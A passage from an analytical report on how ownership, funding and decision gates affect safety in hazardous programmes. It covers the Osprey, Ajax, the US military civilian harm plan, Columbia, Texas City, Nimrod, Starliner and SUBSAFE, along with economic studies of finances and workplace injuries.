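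Other parts of his argument are weaker. He considers hard clutch engagement effectively solved because the services now replace the part after 800 hours, but NAVAIR still wants a redesigned part and expects to finish fitting it in 2034. He also accuses GAO of treating staffing and training as secondary, but GAO's first recommendation was to include them in the programme's risk process.

#### Did the backlog cause the accidents?

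The best evidence that known hazards contributed to accidents comes from NAVAIR rather than GAO. According to Defense One, NAVAIR's reviewers looked at 12 Class A accidents over four years and concluded that known but insufficiently reduced hazards had led to catastrophic outcomes in five of them. The Congressional Research Service also notes that investigators identified component failure as the primary cause of at least two of the four fatal crashes since 2022.

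This links particular hazards to particular accidents, but it does not show that better owners or budgets would have prevented those accidents. More money might not have helped engineers find a fix for the clutch sooner, because they misunderstood the fault. Hazards that are hard to fix also tend to stay on the list and cause accidents, however well the programme is run. And a long list can reflect diligence, since an office that looks harder for hazards will find more.

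Human error also contributes to serious Osprey accidents. It accounted for 138 of the 242 causes that investigators gave, and equipment failure accounted for 73. Defense Department officials told GAO that the two often occur together. A practical test would be to compare hazards within the programme and see whether those with a named owner and agreed funding were closed faster than equally difficult ones without, since there is no second Osprey fleet with the same hazards and a fully funded safety plan. The 2024 action plans should make this comparison possible in a few years.

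### Ajax and the part-time owner

A project's owner may lack the time or information to do the job. The British Army's Ajax armoured vehicle had a senior responsible owner, the British government's title for the official who answers for a project, but whoever held the post also had other duties until the Ministry of Defence appointed a full-time owner in October 2021. By then the army had halted trials because noise and vibration were affecting the soldiers testing the vehicle.

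In an official review published that December, David King, the ministry's director of health and safety, found that nobody had acted on a 2018 safety notice calling for a design change to reduce vibration. Officials had relied on the manufacturer's calculations of safe exposure, against the advice of government specialists, and nobody had heeded warnings from the trials staff. A second review, by the barrister Clive Sheldon in 2023, described a reluctance to raise problems with senior people.

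In November 2025 the ministry declared the first Ajax vehicles ready for operations. Later that month about 30 soldiers reported symptoms after an exercise, and the army paused its use of the vehicle. The minister told Parliament that senior officials had assured him in writing that Ajax was safe. By this stage the programme had a full-time owner and a signed assurance, but the assurance was only as reliable as the evidence the officials had seen.

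### The civilian harm plan

The managers of the Osprey and Ajax at least officially wanted to reduce the risks. The US military's plan to reduce civilian harm from its operations is a harder test, because leaders at the Department of Defense (DoD) changed their minds about it. The DoD Inspector General (2026) followed the plan from its launch in August 2022 until most of the work had stopped.

On paper the plan was unusually thorough, with 11 objectives and 133 actions, each due in one of four phases ending in September 2025. The pace was optimistic, as officials had to complete 26 actions within about five weeks of publication and another 73 in the following year. A steering committee oversaw the work, and one of its three chairs was the department's chief financial officer, which gave the plan a direct link to the budget.

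Congress had also backed the commitment in law. In 2018 it required the department to name a senior civilian official responsible for its policy on civilian casualties, and it later required the department to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which provides expertise and training to military commands. The department named a deputy under secretary in October 2018 but did not issue the policy until December 2023.

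Ownership of the individual actions was much weaker. The committee did not settle which offices were responsible until December 2024, when the plan had less than a year to run. Even then, it assigned some actions simply to "combatant commands", the headquarters that direct US military operations. The Joint Staff, which supports the most senior military officers, disputed this finding, saying the committee had approved a memo assigning every action. The Inspector General kept the finding because the Joint Staff had supplied no new evidence.

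The committee also tracked progress with a tool in which offices reported on their own work, and an official admitted that the tool's data was incomplete and inaccurate. The department had not decided what would count as success either. GAO's *Civilian Harm* (2024) had recommended measuring whether the plan reduced harm, after officials in one part of the department said they did not know the plan's end state. The department rejected the recommendation, so it could have finished all 133 actions without knowing whether it was harming fewer civilians.

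The department had still hired more than 160 people by the end of 2024, against an original plan for 166 full-time posts, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*. Its author works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), which campaigns for such programmes. By February 2025 the Inspector General rated six or seven of the 11 objectives "mostly complete" (the report's appendix and main text give different totals) and the rest "partially complete". The test was fairly generous, since work that was merely on track also earned credit. Staff were also developing a central database of incidents, due in October 2025, but testers found it unusable.

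#### How the plan came apart

The reversal took a little over a year and began with proposals, not orders:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary separately proposed eliminating or shrinking the centre. The Army secretary also proposed scrapping the plan and the policy |
| March 2025 | One combatant command had already given up most of its staff and duties in this area |
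| May 2025 | The department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre |
| June 2025 | The department's budget estimates for 2026 cut the programme's funding and posts |
| September 2025 | The final deadline passed without a single objective fully complete. The steering committee had not met since December 2024, and the Army had stopped funding the database |
| April 2026 | The defence secretary had still not announced a decision on the proposals |

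Offices dismantled much of the programme while they waited for a decision. One official told the Inspector General that their command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change a great deal. That was a reasonable choice for one command, but the plan stopped when many commands made it.

The plan set deadlines for building the programme but had no equivalent decision gate for dismantling it. Officials in the Joint Staff and combatant commands warned that the cuts would increase the danger to civilians and US forces. But nobody had to sign a risk acceptance before the staff left, as an official must before crews fly an Osprey with a serious hazard. The Inspector General afterwards recommended something similar, a plan that sets out "the risks assumed" and the people and tools the department needs to comply with the law.

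The under secretary for policy, Elbridge Colby, replied in December 2025 that the department already complied because it had named the senior official the law required and the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a compliance plan and wanted the centre and the policy to reflect "the current leadership's priorities and direction". He promised to review the centre by the end of January 2026 and the policy by the end of that year. The Inspector General answered that the law also requires the named official to develop the policy and oversee compliance with it, and gives the centre specific tasks. Three of the centre's nine legal purposes depended on the unfinished database. Both of the Inspector General's recommendations were still unresolved in May 2026.

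Just Security reports that staff numbers fell to about a tenth of their peak and that the centre shrank from nearly 40 people to seven. It also reports that Congress provided $11.6 million for 2026, although the department had asked for cuts. The department had earlier estimated that it needed $72.8 million, and CIVIC could not establish how the department was using the money it received. These figures come from an interested party, but they fit the Inspector General's description.

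The law probably saved the centre, because officials who wanted to abolish it had to ask Congress. But the law protected the centre's existence better than its capacity to do its work. A legal duty to name an owner is particularly easy to meet formally, because the department only has to name someone. A duty to keep a minimum number of staff, or to get approval before moving them, would have been harder to meet just by giving someone a title.

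Nobody yet knows how many civilian deaths the cuts have caused. CIVIC argues that the cuts have made mistakes more likely and investigations slower, and reports that the team covering the Middle East fell from about ten people to one during thousands of strikes on Iran. Its argument is plausible, but US military activity expanded at the same time, so a rise in casualties would not by itself show that the cuts were responsible.

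### The Pentagon's AI plans

GAO found milder versions of the same weaknesses in the department's plans for artificial intelligence. These audits cover the adoption of AI rather than its safety, and are mainly of historical interest here. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examined nine AI strategies and plans and found that none fully described the resources and investments needed or the risks of adopting AI. The department had also not yet defined who was responsible for what when its organisations worked together on AI.

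GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the US Department of Defense had identified what types of AI jobs existed but had not made anyone responsible for the remaining steps, such as marking those jobs in its personnel systems. The department could not identify its AI staff or say how many more it needed. An organisation in that position would struggle to promise enough people for safety testing.

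GAO's latest published updates, from August and September 2025, give the following position:

| Year | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Include all elements of a full strategy, such as resources, in future AI plans | Closed |
| 2022 | Set a procedure for reviewing the strategy | Closed |
| 2022 | Produce a roadmap for the inventory of AI projects and budgets | Closed |
| 2022 | Define outcomes and performance measures | Closed |
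| 2022 | Produce a roadmap for a shared AI development platform | Closed |
| 2022 | Agree common terminology | Closed |
| 2022 | Define roles and responsibilities for joint work | Open |
| 2023 | Assign responsibility for identifying the AI workforce | Open |
| 2023 | Set a timeline for doing so | Open |
| 2023 | Bring the staffing plan into line with other strategies | Partly addressed |

The department closed the recommendations that it could meet mainly by writing a document. It has been slower with those that require it to tell particular organisations what they must do. It planned to define roles in a directive after its chief AI office received a charter in November 2024, but had not published the directive when it reorganised the office in August 2025. It also told GAO that it needed more money to finish identifying its AI workforce.

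A closed recommendation does not always mean that the original problem has gone. GAO closed the first recommendation because the department's 2023 strategy included the principles of GAO's own accountability framework, but this does not show that each plan has enough money. It closed the one on the development platform after the department dropped the platform and adopted alternatives. That may have been sensible, but it would appear as a promise kept in a simple count of closed recommendations.

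### What an audit can establish

Auditors can check an organisation's account of its owners, dates and budgets against its files, and the audited department can challenge the findings in print, as the Joint Staff did. But auditors may be refused access. Officials turned down requests from the Inspector General's staff to watch a steering committee meeting and to use the tracking tool.

Auditors are much less able to judge whether the mechanisms prevent harm, since they usually arrive after something has gone wrong. A programme without proper owners often has too little money as well, so auditors can't easily separate the effects of poor ownership from those of underfunding.

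The civilian harm evaluation is a partial exception because it began in October 2024, before the change of direction. Its auditors assessed the plan in February 2025, when most objectives were more than half complete, and again in July, when they rated every objective at risk. The deadlines and the legally responsible official had not changed, but the plan had lost the support of senior leaders and was losing staff and money. Even this comparison cannot show whether the loss of support or the loss of resources did more damage, because some offices stopped work as soon as they heard that their leaders might no longer want the plan.

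## What accident inquiries found and what changed afterwards

*We failed them*, an article in The Space Review, reports that investigators of the troubled 2024 flight of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers. Three earlier inquiries, into accidents involving a space shuttle, an oil refinery and a military aircraft, also looked closely at who was responsible for a danger, who paid for safety and who could have stopped the work.

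### Columbia: safety staff paid by the programme they checked

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

The shuttle programme had lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, and NASA repeatedly took money from it to cover overspending on the International Space Station. NASA also tied shuttle launches to the station's construction timetable. The board found intense pressure to deliver one part of the station by a date that the board considered artificial.

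Safety staff were badly placed to resist this pressure, because NASA had never properly separated their funding from the work they checked. Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, but the offices' funding remained linked to the programmes they oversaw. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission called for a headquarters safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office within weeks but did not give it that authority. In 1990 government auditors found that safety offices at NASA's field centres still got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. The auditors called for central funding, which NASA had still not introduced when Columbia was lost.

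NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of trouble. The board found that, in practice, safety staff stayed silent and often accepted serious risks without analysis to support them. The engineers who studied the foam strike during the flight were well led and had the right expertise, but their remit was vague and they had little direct contact with the mission's managers. Employees may find it hard to use a power to stop work when everyone holds it, especially against a manager who pays their salary.

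In 2002 a task force had proposed a firmer gate, under which NASA, the contractor and an independent safety organisation would each hold one of "three keys" and the shuttle could not launch without all three. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to shut down launch preparations. Board member Stephen Turcotte said "The programme should not be deciding its own margins", according to Warwick's report for FlightGlobal, and the board wanted engineers outside the programme to control technical requirements and any waivers to them.

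### Texas City: cuts without an owner for the consequences

In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and ignited, causing an explosion that killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and urged BP to set up a panel to examine safety at all five of its American refineries. BP did so, under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The board and the panel both published their findings in 2007.

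The Chemical Safety Board traced the accident partly to BP's budgets. After BP merged with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, it told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%, and in 2004 it asked for another 25% cut. Texas City reduced its central training staff from 28 to 8 and left one operator at a control panel that two had shared. It also kept the old vent stack, despite several chances to replace it with a flare that would have burned off escaping vapour. The agency concluded that cost-cutting and production pressure had damaged safety, although BP strongly disagreed with parts of its report.

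The Baker panel was more cautious. It found that BP had not always provided enough resources to prevent fires and explosions, but it lacked the evidence to conclude that BP had deliberately withheld money from safety to cut costs. These findings are compatible, because executives who set one savings target for the whole company can leave safety work short of resources without deciding to, when people below them choose which posts to cut.

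Neither inquiry found a senior person whose job was to notice the combined effect. According to the Chemical Safety Board, no member of BP's board of directors was responsible for checking the company's programmes to prevent major accidents. The Baker panel found no high-ranking leader dedicated to this work in the refining business. BP tracked injuries such as falls and cuts and was reassured by the low rate, but that rate is a poor guide to the chance of an explosion. Managers were attending to the kind of safety they could easily count, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

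The refinery also had a decision gate. Its rules required a safety review, signed by managers, before workers restarted a unit after major maintenance. Nobody carried out the review before this restart.

### Nimrod: an owner and a safety case

BP's refining business had no owner for major hazards. The Royal Air Force did have one for its Nimrod surveillance aircraft, as well as a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that equipment is safe enough to use. A Nimrod still caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, minutes after refuelling in mid-air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died.

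The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, and he published the *Nimrod Review* in 2009. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and did not disclose those figures at the meeting where it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ, a defence research company acting as independent adviser, endorsed the safety case without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave found that nearly everyone assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

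The leader of the ministry's Nimrod team had a formal letter making him answerable for the aircraft's airworthiness. According to the review, he passed the safety case to a more junior officer and gave it too little attention. He and his colleagues were also working through years of reorganisation, and the military logistics organisation had a target to cut costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave concluded that airworthiness had suffered as a result. I think this case should worry advocates of named owners more than Texas City, because Nimrod already had a named owner, an independent adviser and an approval meeting.

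### Starliner: a risk accepted under the wrong description

Starliner is a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station. In 2014 NASA awarded fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). The companies own their vehicles and NASA buys flights. NASA wanted two suppliers in case one could not fly.

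Starliner first carried a crew in June 2024. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked safely. After weeks of argument, NASA sent the capsule home empty. The two astronauts, who had expected to be away for about eight days, came back on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

The thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's earlier flights, which carried no crew. Tests before the first flight, in 2019, had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than engineers had proved they could withstand. NASA formally accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving this. The investigators concluded that the decision had mischaracterised how serious the danger was, The Space Review reports. Officials had therefore accepted a milder risk than the astronauts faced.

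The Starliner programme was under schedule pressure for years. In 41 of the 60 months before the flight, it was within six months of a planned launch date. A team that expects to launch soon has little reason to begin a year-long redesign, although the repeated delays would have left time for one. Some witnesses also believed that managers in NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which oversees the contracts, could succeed only if Starliner launched. NASA now accepts that its wish for two suppliers influenced engineering decisions.

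It was also unclear who owned decisions. A Boeing-led meeting assessed the data, and a NASA board then asked for more analysis. The *Annual Report 2024* (2025) of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, noted confusion over how the two groups were related. The panel also could not tell how a requirement for backup thrusters on the crew module came to be waived, apparently without the test or flight data to justify it. One of the module's thrusters failed during the empty return. According to the investigators, the failure of one more would have killed a crew.

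NASA could have settled the question of ownership early by declaring a mishap. A declaration would have passed responsibility for the investigation to NASA's safety office, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* reports that NASA took 21 months to make one and attributes the delay to ambiguous rules. Jared Isaacman, who became head of NASA in December 2025, said concern for the Starliner programme's reputation had also contributed, according to *NASA shakes up leadership of human spaceflight program*. The advisory panel's following annual report, quoted by SpaceQ, called the delay "a diffusion of safety accountability".

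### How SUBSAFE certifies a submarine

The longest-running reform of this kind began after the submarine USS Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. A pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. During Thresher's last overhaul, the Navy tested its joints with a new ultrasonic method, but only where this would not delay the ship. Inspectors checked 145 of about 3,000 joints and found 14% of those checked substandard. If the rest were similar, Thresher went to sea with about 420 substandard joints.

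SUBSAFE, the programme the Navy set up within months, is meant to make that kind of compromise impossible. It works roughly as follows:

1. Engineers mark out everything that keeps the sea out or lets the submarine surface in an emergency, including the hull and any pipe exposed to full sea pressure. The programme covers nothing else.
2. The shipyard keeps proof for each item, such as the composition of the metal and the test results for each weld. The Navy calls this objective quality evidence, meaning facts that somebody else can verify. An engineer's confidence in a joint does not count.
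3. Auditors from outside the project check the submarine and its records before it goes to sea, and the shipyard has to resolve what they find.
4. The Navy certifies the submarine to dive to its full permitted depth.
5. Anyone who later opens a certified part for maintenance has to document the work and prove the part sound again. If required inspections fall overdue, the Navy can limit how deep the submarine may dive.

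Programme managers control the money and schedule, a separate group of engineers decides what is technically acceptable, and safety and quality staff check that everyone complies. A manager can choose the cheapest design, but only from those the engineers accept.

SUBSAFE has had less effect than the loss figures the Navy often cites suggest. The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963 and has lost only one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. But accidents had already become much rarer by the 1950s. Of the three submarines the Navy lost by accident between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, one had a battery explosion, another collided with a warship, and only Thresher sank from the sort of failure SUBSAFE covers. No certified submarine has been lost to such a failure in more than 60 years, which is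 still impressive, but better steel and design probably deserve some of the credit.

Certification also depends on genuine evidence. A metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls from 1985 until 2017, when a colleague noticed. The paperwork looked complete throughout. No submarine sank as a result, perhaps because designers had left a wide safety margin.

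### Who can say no at NASA

After Columbia, NASA created separately funded technical authorities, which dealt with the problem auditors had raised in 1990. The project manager still runs the project, but must ask the relevant technical authority to waive a technical requirement. If a safety risk remains, the technical authority must agree that it is acceptable, and the people who will be exposed to it, or their representative, must consent.

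If the manager and the technical authority disagree on something serious, either can start a formal dissent. They write down the facts they agree on, their two positions and what each would mean in practice, and send this to the next level of management on both sides. If the managers there also disagree, the dissent goes up another level, and it can reach the head of NASA. In an emergency, the two sides can make their case in person and do the paperwork later.

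The veto does not always stop work, because NASA's rules let a project manager continue "at risk" while others settle the dispute, provided that more senior people know. This prevents a minor dispute from halting a large project, but the work may be difficult to undo by the time the dispute is settled.

In 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declared the shuttle not ready because foam might still break off one part of the fuel tank. Their objection reached Michael Griffin, then head of NASA, who overruled them. They did not appeal further, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well. A dissent process can guarantee at most that the person in charge hears the objection and decides openly, as Griffin did.

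It is harder to show that the post-Columbia reforms made the shuttle safer. An independent group judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight, but a large piece of foam still came off during that flight, according to BTW Media. The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew. But it had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about two in three even without any improvement. The shuttle had also flown 87 safe missions after Challenger before Columbia was lost.

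### Why this did not prevent the Starliner problems

Technical authorities with protected funding were well established when NASA accepted the thruster risk. Several causes are consistent with the evidence, and they probably acted together.

The most important lesson is that technical authorities can only judge the evidence they have access to. Under a fixed-price contract for a service, Boeing owned the design and NASA had limited access to the details. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that NASA did not use even its limited rights to Boeing's flight simulator training data, and so never fully analysed failures in the simulator. The office attributed much of this to overconfidence in Boeing, which had long experience of spaceflight and was using some parts that had flown before. An official who is fully independent of the schedule can still approve something dangerous if there is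 little evidence and the supplier has a good reputation.

The system was designed to protect technical authorities from a project manager who wants to save money, but the pressure also came from higher up. The whole agency wanted a second supplier, and so, presumably, did many of the people who would have considered an escalated dissent. Scientific American reports that staff outside Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program told investigators they felt excluded from decisions. Others said that arguing against the prevailing view was like "pushing a rock uphill". A right to dissent is less useful to people who hear about the discussion late or expect to lose.

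Some of the gates also depended on the programme to trigger them. NASA did not have to hand the investigation to the safety office until it declared a mishap, and the people deciding whether to declare one had reasons not to. The advisory panel has since recommended that NASA promptly declare a mishap after any event that affects the safety of the crew or spacecraft. The decision would then depend on the facts of the event rather than on concerns about reputation, though somebody would still have to judge which events meet that definition.

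The system arguably worked in the end, as NASA refused to bring the astronauts home on Starliner. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reported that technical authorities had "an appropriate voice" in that decision. But refusing was much easier by then, because a SpaceX capsule was available and the flight had already met the objectives that needed a crew on board. At the earlier gate, before launch, a refusal would have meant another delay to a programme already years late. SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced* reports that NASA found a helium leak and a design weakness by chance shortly before lift-off and went ahead.

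The panel now says technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, enough resources and lasting support from leaders, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). Resources may be the next weak point. SpaceQ reports that NASA's workforce is heading for about 15,000 by the end of 2026, its smallest since 1960, and that experienced people have been leaving unusually fast.

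A week after the Starliner report, the head of space operations retired and the manager of the Commercial Crew Program moved to NASA's Moon lander programme, although NASA did not publicly link either change to Starliner. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026) reports that Boeing's next crew will have to wait until 2028 while engineers complete further safety redesigns. The delay is better evidence than the departures that the decision gate is working, because Isaacman has said that NASA will not fly another crew until engineers understand and correct the faults and fully qualify the propulsion system, and so far NASA has put that condition ahead of the schedule.

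### Britain's duty holders

The *Nimrod Review* led Britain to create the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator inside the Ministry of Defence, in 2010. It also led to the duty holder system, under which named officers answer personally for risk to life from military flying. They form a chain of three:

| Duty holder | Typical post | What they do about a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Commander of an air base or similar unit | Manages the risk day to day, and passes it up if they cannot reduce it enough |
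| Operating | Senior officer in charge of a group of units | Weighs the risk across several units, and can find more resources or change the task |
| Senior | Head of the Navy, Army or Air Force | Makes the final decision within that service |

A duty holder must reduce each risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth, then judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. If it isn't, they must restrict or stop the flying. The same officer is accountable for everything that could kill a crew, and so has a reason to add the risks together. Nobody had to do this for the Osprey's 12 catastrophic hazards.

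The power to stop operations has been used. In April 2014 the Royal Air Force grounded its whole fleet of cadet training gliders because it could not show that they were airworthy. Many never flew again, and thousands of teenagers missed out on flying. The case is low-profile, but it shows an organisation accepting large and visible disruption before anyone had died.

Funding is a weaker part of the system, because a base commander can stop an aircraft from flying but usually cannot buy new equipment for it. In July 2012 two Tornado jets collided off Scotland and three airmen died. The inquiry listed the lack of a collision warning system among the factors, and the ministry had been considering one since the 1990s. A duty holder who cannot buy the equipment can ground the aircraft, fly it under restrictions or accept the risk until someone else finds the money. The Air Force needs its jets,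 so grounding them for years is rarely a serious option.

### Safety spending ordered by prosecutors

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that employees had misled the US aviation regulator about the plane's flight-control software, and the Department of Justice agreed not to prosecute if the company improved its compliance programme. In 2024, after a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight, the department decided that Boeing had broken that agreement. A new agreement in May 2025 commits Boeing to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, on top of a fine and payments to the victims' families.

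Managers cannot quietly cut this spending, because prosecutors can reopen the case if Boeing does not make it. But the amount is modest, about 0.7% of Boeing's 2024 revenue. A company can also meet a spending target without buying anything useful, for instance by relabelling work it would have done anyway. A plea deal that a judge rejected in 2024 would have added an independent monitor, but under the 2025 agreement Boeing hires a consultant instead. When Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the criminal case in November 2025 at the Justice Department's request, he wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe.

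After the explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP paid a $21 million fine and promised the workplace safety regulator that it would correct the hazards. Four years later, inspectors found much of the work undone and proposed $87 million in further penalties. BP settled part of the case in 2010 by paying $50.6 million and committing at least $500 million to safety at the refinery. The regulator discovered the broken promise only through a second inspection, which suggests that follow-up visits matter at least as much as the sums involved. The reforms also did little for other parts of the company. In April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig.

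### Judging decisions by how they turned out

The advisory panel's two accounts of Starliner illustrate hindsight. In January 2025 the panel cited the decisions made during the flight as an example of a strong safety culture, in which NASA had demanded proof that the return would be safe. A year later it criticised unclear authority and a failure to declare a mishap. Some people interviewed by the investigators remembered the opposite burden of proof, and felt that they had to show the capsule was unsafe. In 1996 the panel had also found that a new contract to streamline the shuttle programme had not created unacceptable risks. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later criticised that contract for weakening safety oversight.

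Hindsight only partly explains why the panel changed its view. Its members watched formal meetings as guests, whereas the investigators later spoke to people in private. The January report had already flagged the unclear roles and the unexplained waiver. The leadership also changed, and Isaacman, who sharply criticised his predecessors, had flown twice on SpaceX's rival capsule. But the investigators finished their report in November 2025, the month before he took office, so its findings can't simply reflect his views.

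A bigger difficulty is that inquiries begin with failures. All four of these found pressure from money or deadlines, but the strength of that evidence depends on how common such pressure is when nothing goes wrong. Suppose that 80% of all hazardous projects, safe or not, are short of money or time. Four projects picked at random would then all be under that pressure about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The Columbia board also compared its findings with those on Challenger, and Haddon-Cave compared his with those on Columbia, so each knew what the earlier inquiry had found and may have been quicker to see the same thing.

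Starliner is the only one of these cases that has a rough comparison. SpaceX developed its capsule for the same NASA programme, under the same kind of contract and with the same technical authorities, and has flown crews since 2020. So neither the fixed-price contract nor any weakness in the technical authorities that applied equally to both companies can fully explain Starliner's problems. The inspector general's finding about overconfidence fits better, because NASA's trust in Boeing's experience was specific to Boeing. Two companies are too few to settle the matter, and SpaceX may have had better engineers on the project.

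## Statistical studies of money, risk officers and safety

Economists have compared thousands of workplaces and hundreds of banks, but they had to study harms common enough to count, mainly workplace injuries and bank losses.

### Injuries when money is short

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched a US government survey of injuries from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies. It compared each workplace with itself in other years, so lasting differences between workplaces, such as a sawmill and an office, could not explain the result. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries the next year rose by 5.6% of the average rate. The average workplace had about four injuries a year per 100 workers, so the increase is roughly one extra injury a year for every 430 workers. That is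 still larger than existing estimates of the effect of a safety inspection that ends in a penalty.

Debt may not cause the injuries. A badly run company can borrow too much and also injure its staff, and a fast-growing one may borrow to expand while its new workers are still inexperienced. Injuries also cost money and could push a company into debt, but they had no relation to debt in later years, which counts against that explanation. Cash flow and cash reserves had no relation to injuries once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, which is a bigger problem for the claim that debt causes injuries. They warn against treating the link as strong evidence for that claim.

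They therefore looked at three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons that probably had nothing to do with safety, and compared the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones:

| Event | Companies affected | Fewer injuries with more cash (one standard deviation) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with profits held abroad | 8.7% | The estimate is less certain when the matched workplaces are in the same industry |
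| Credit squeeze, 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% | Injury rates in the two groups were already following different trends |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Oil companies, at their non-oil workplaces | 8.4% | Only 19 companies were affected |

These percentages are scaled up. Injuries fell by only about 2.4% after the tax holiday itself, and 8.7% is the estimated effect of a windfall more than three times as large. Still, the three events affected mostly different companies and the results were all in the same direction, so a single alternative explanation is unlikely to account for them.

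Cohn and Wardlaw could not observe safety spending, because companies generally do not track it. They can show that injuries tend to rise when money is short, but not which safety work managers cut or whether a protected budget would have prevented the cuts.

### Injuries when a target is close

A company can have enough money and still cut safety work to please investors. eBay's share price once fell 22% after the company missed analysts' quarterly forecast by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). A manager who is slightly short of a forecast therefore has a strong reason to make up the difference.

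Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used workplace records from the US safety regulator to compare companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts with those that missed or comfortably beat them. Injury and illness rates were higher at companies that met or just beat forecasts, by 10 to 15% according to Ozel in *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations* (2017). The higher rates were associated with heavier workloads and unusually deep cuts in discretionary spending, the costs managers can most easily postpone.

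Poor finances alone can't easily explain this pattern, because the companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries. The main reason to doubt a causal link is that companies do not land just above a forecast at random. A late rush of orders could lift profits to the forecast and exhaust the workers without any manager deciding to sacrifice safety. But a rush of orders doesn't explain the spending cuts as easily.

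Later research also links financial pressure to less safe work, but suggests that more money does not always make work safer. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), a working paper, finds that safety for ordinary workers gets worse after a company breaks a condition of a loan, which gives lenders more say over how the business runs. It attributes the decline to the cost cuts that lenders impose.

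*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines, whose income depends on world prices that no single mine controls. Higher metal prices substantially increased both injuries and breaches of safety rules. Every hour of production was worth more, so stopping to repair a machine or train a worker cost more. Extra cash reduced injuries when it came from events that did not make production more valuable.

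This is close to what the multitask model predicts when the reward for speed rises. It also suggests that a prosperous company racing to meet demand may be more dangerous than one would guess from its accounts. A safety budget would help less in such a company if managers could still divert the staff it funds to other work.

Cohn and Wardlaw also cite a contrary result, a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. The study had a small sample, and it counted only violations found by inspectors, so it could miss cuts to safety spending that injure people without breaking a rule.

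### What strong risk management goes with

Banks offer the best statistics on owners, because many of them appointed a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees risk across the whole company. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 72 large US bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks, for each year from 1994 to 2009. Their index has six parts:

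- whether the company has a chief risk officer
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether they are among the five best-paid executives
- how their pay compares with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance
- whether the committee meets more often than average

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six features into an index, using a statistical method that gives most weight to features that tend to occur together. The index uses rank and pay as signs of influence, and doesn't record whether the risk officer could block a trade. Some of the pay figures are estimates, since companies must disclose pay only for their top five executives.

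The main outcome is tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli define as the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The typical figure was 4.7%. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had tail risk about 5% lower in the following year (a fall of 4.4% instead of 4.7%), or 13% lower (a fall of 4.1%) when they compared each company with itself over time.

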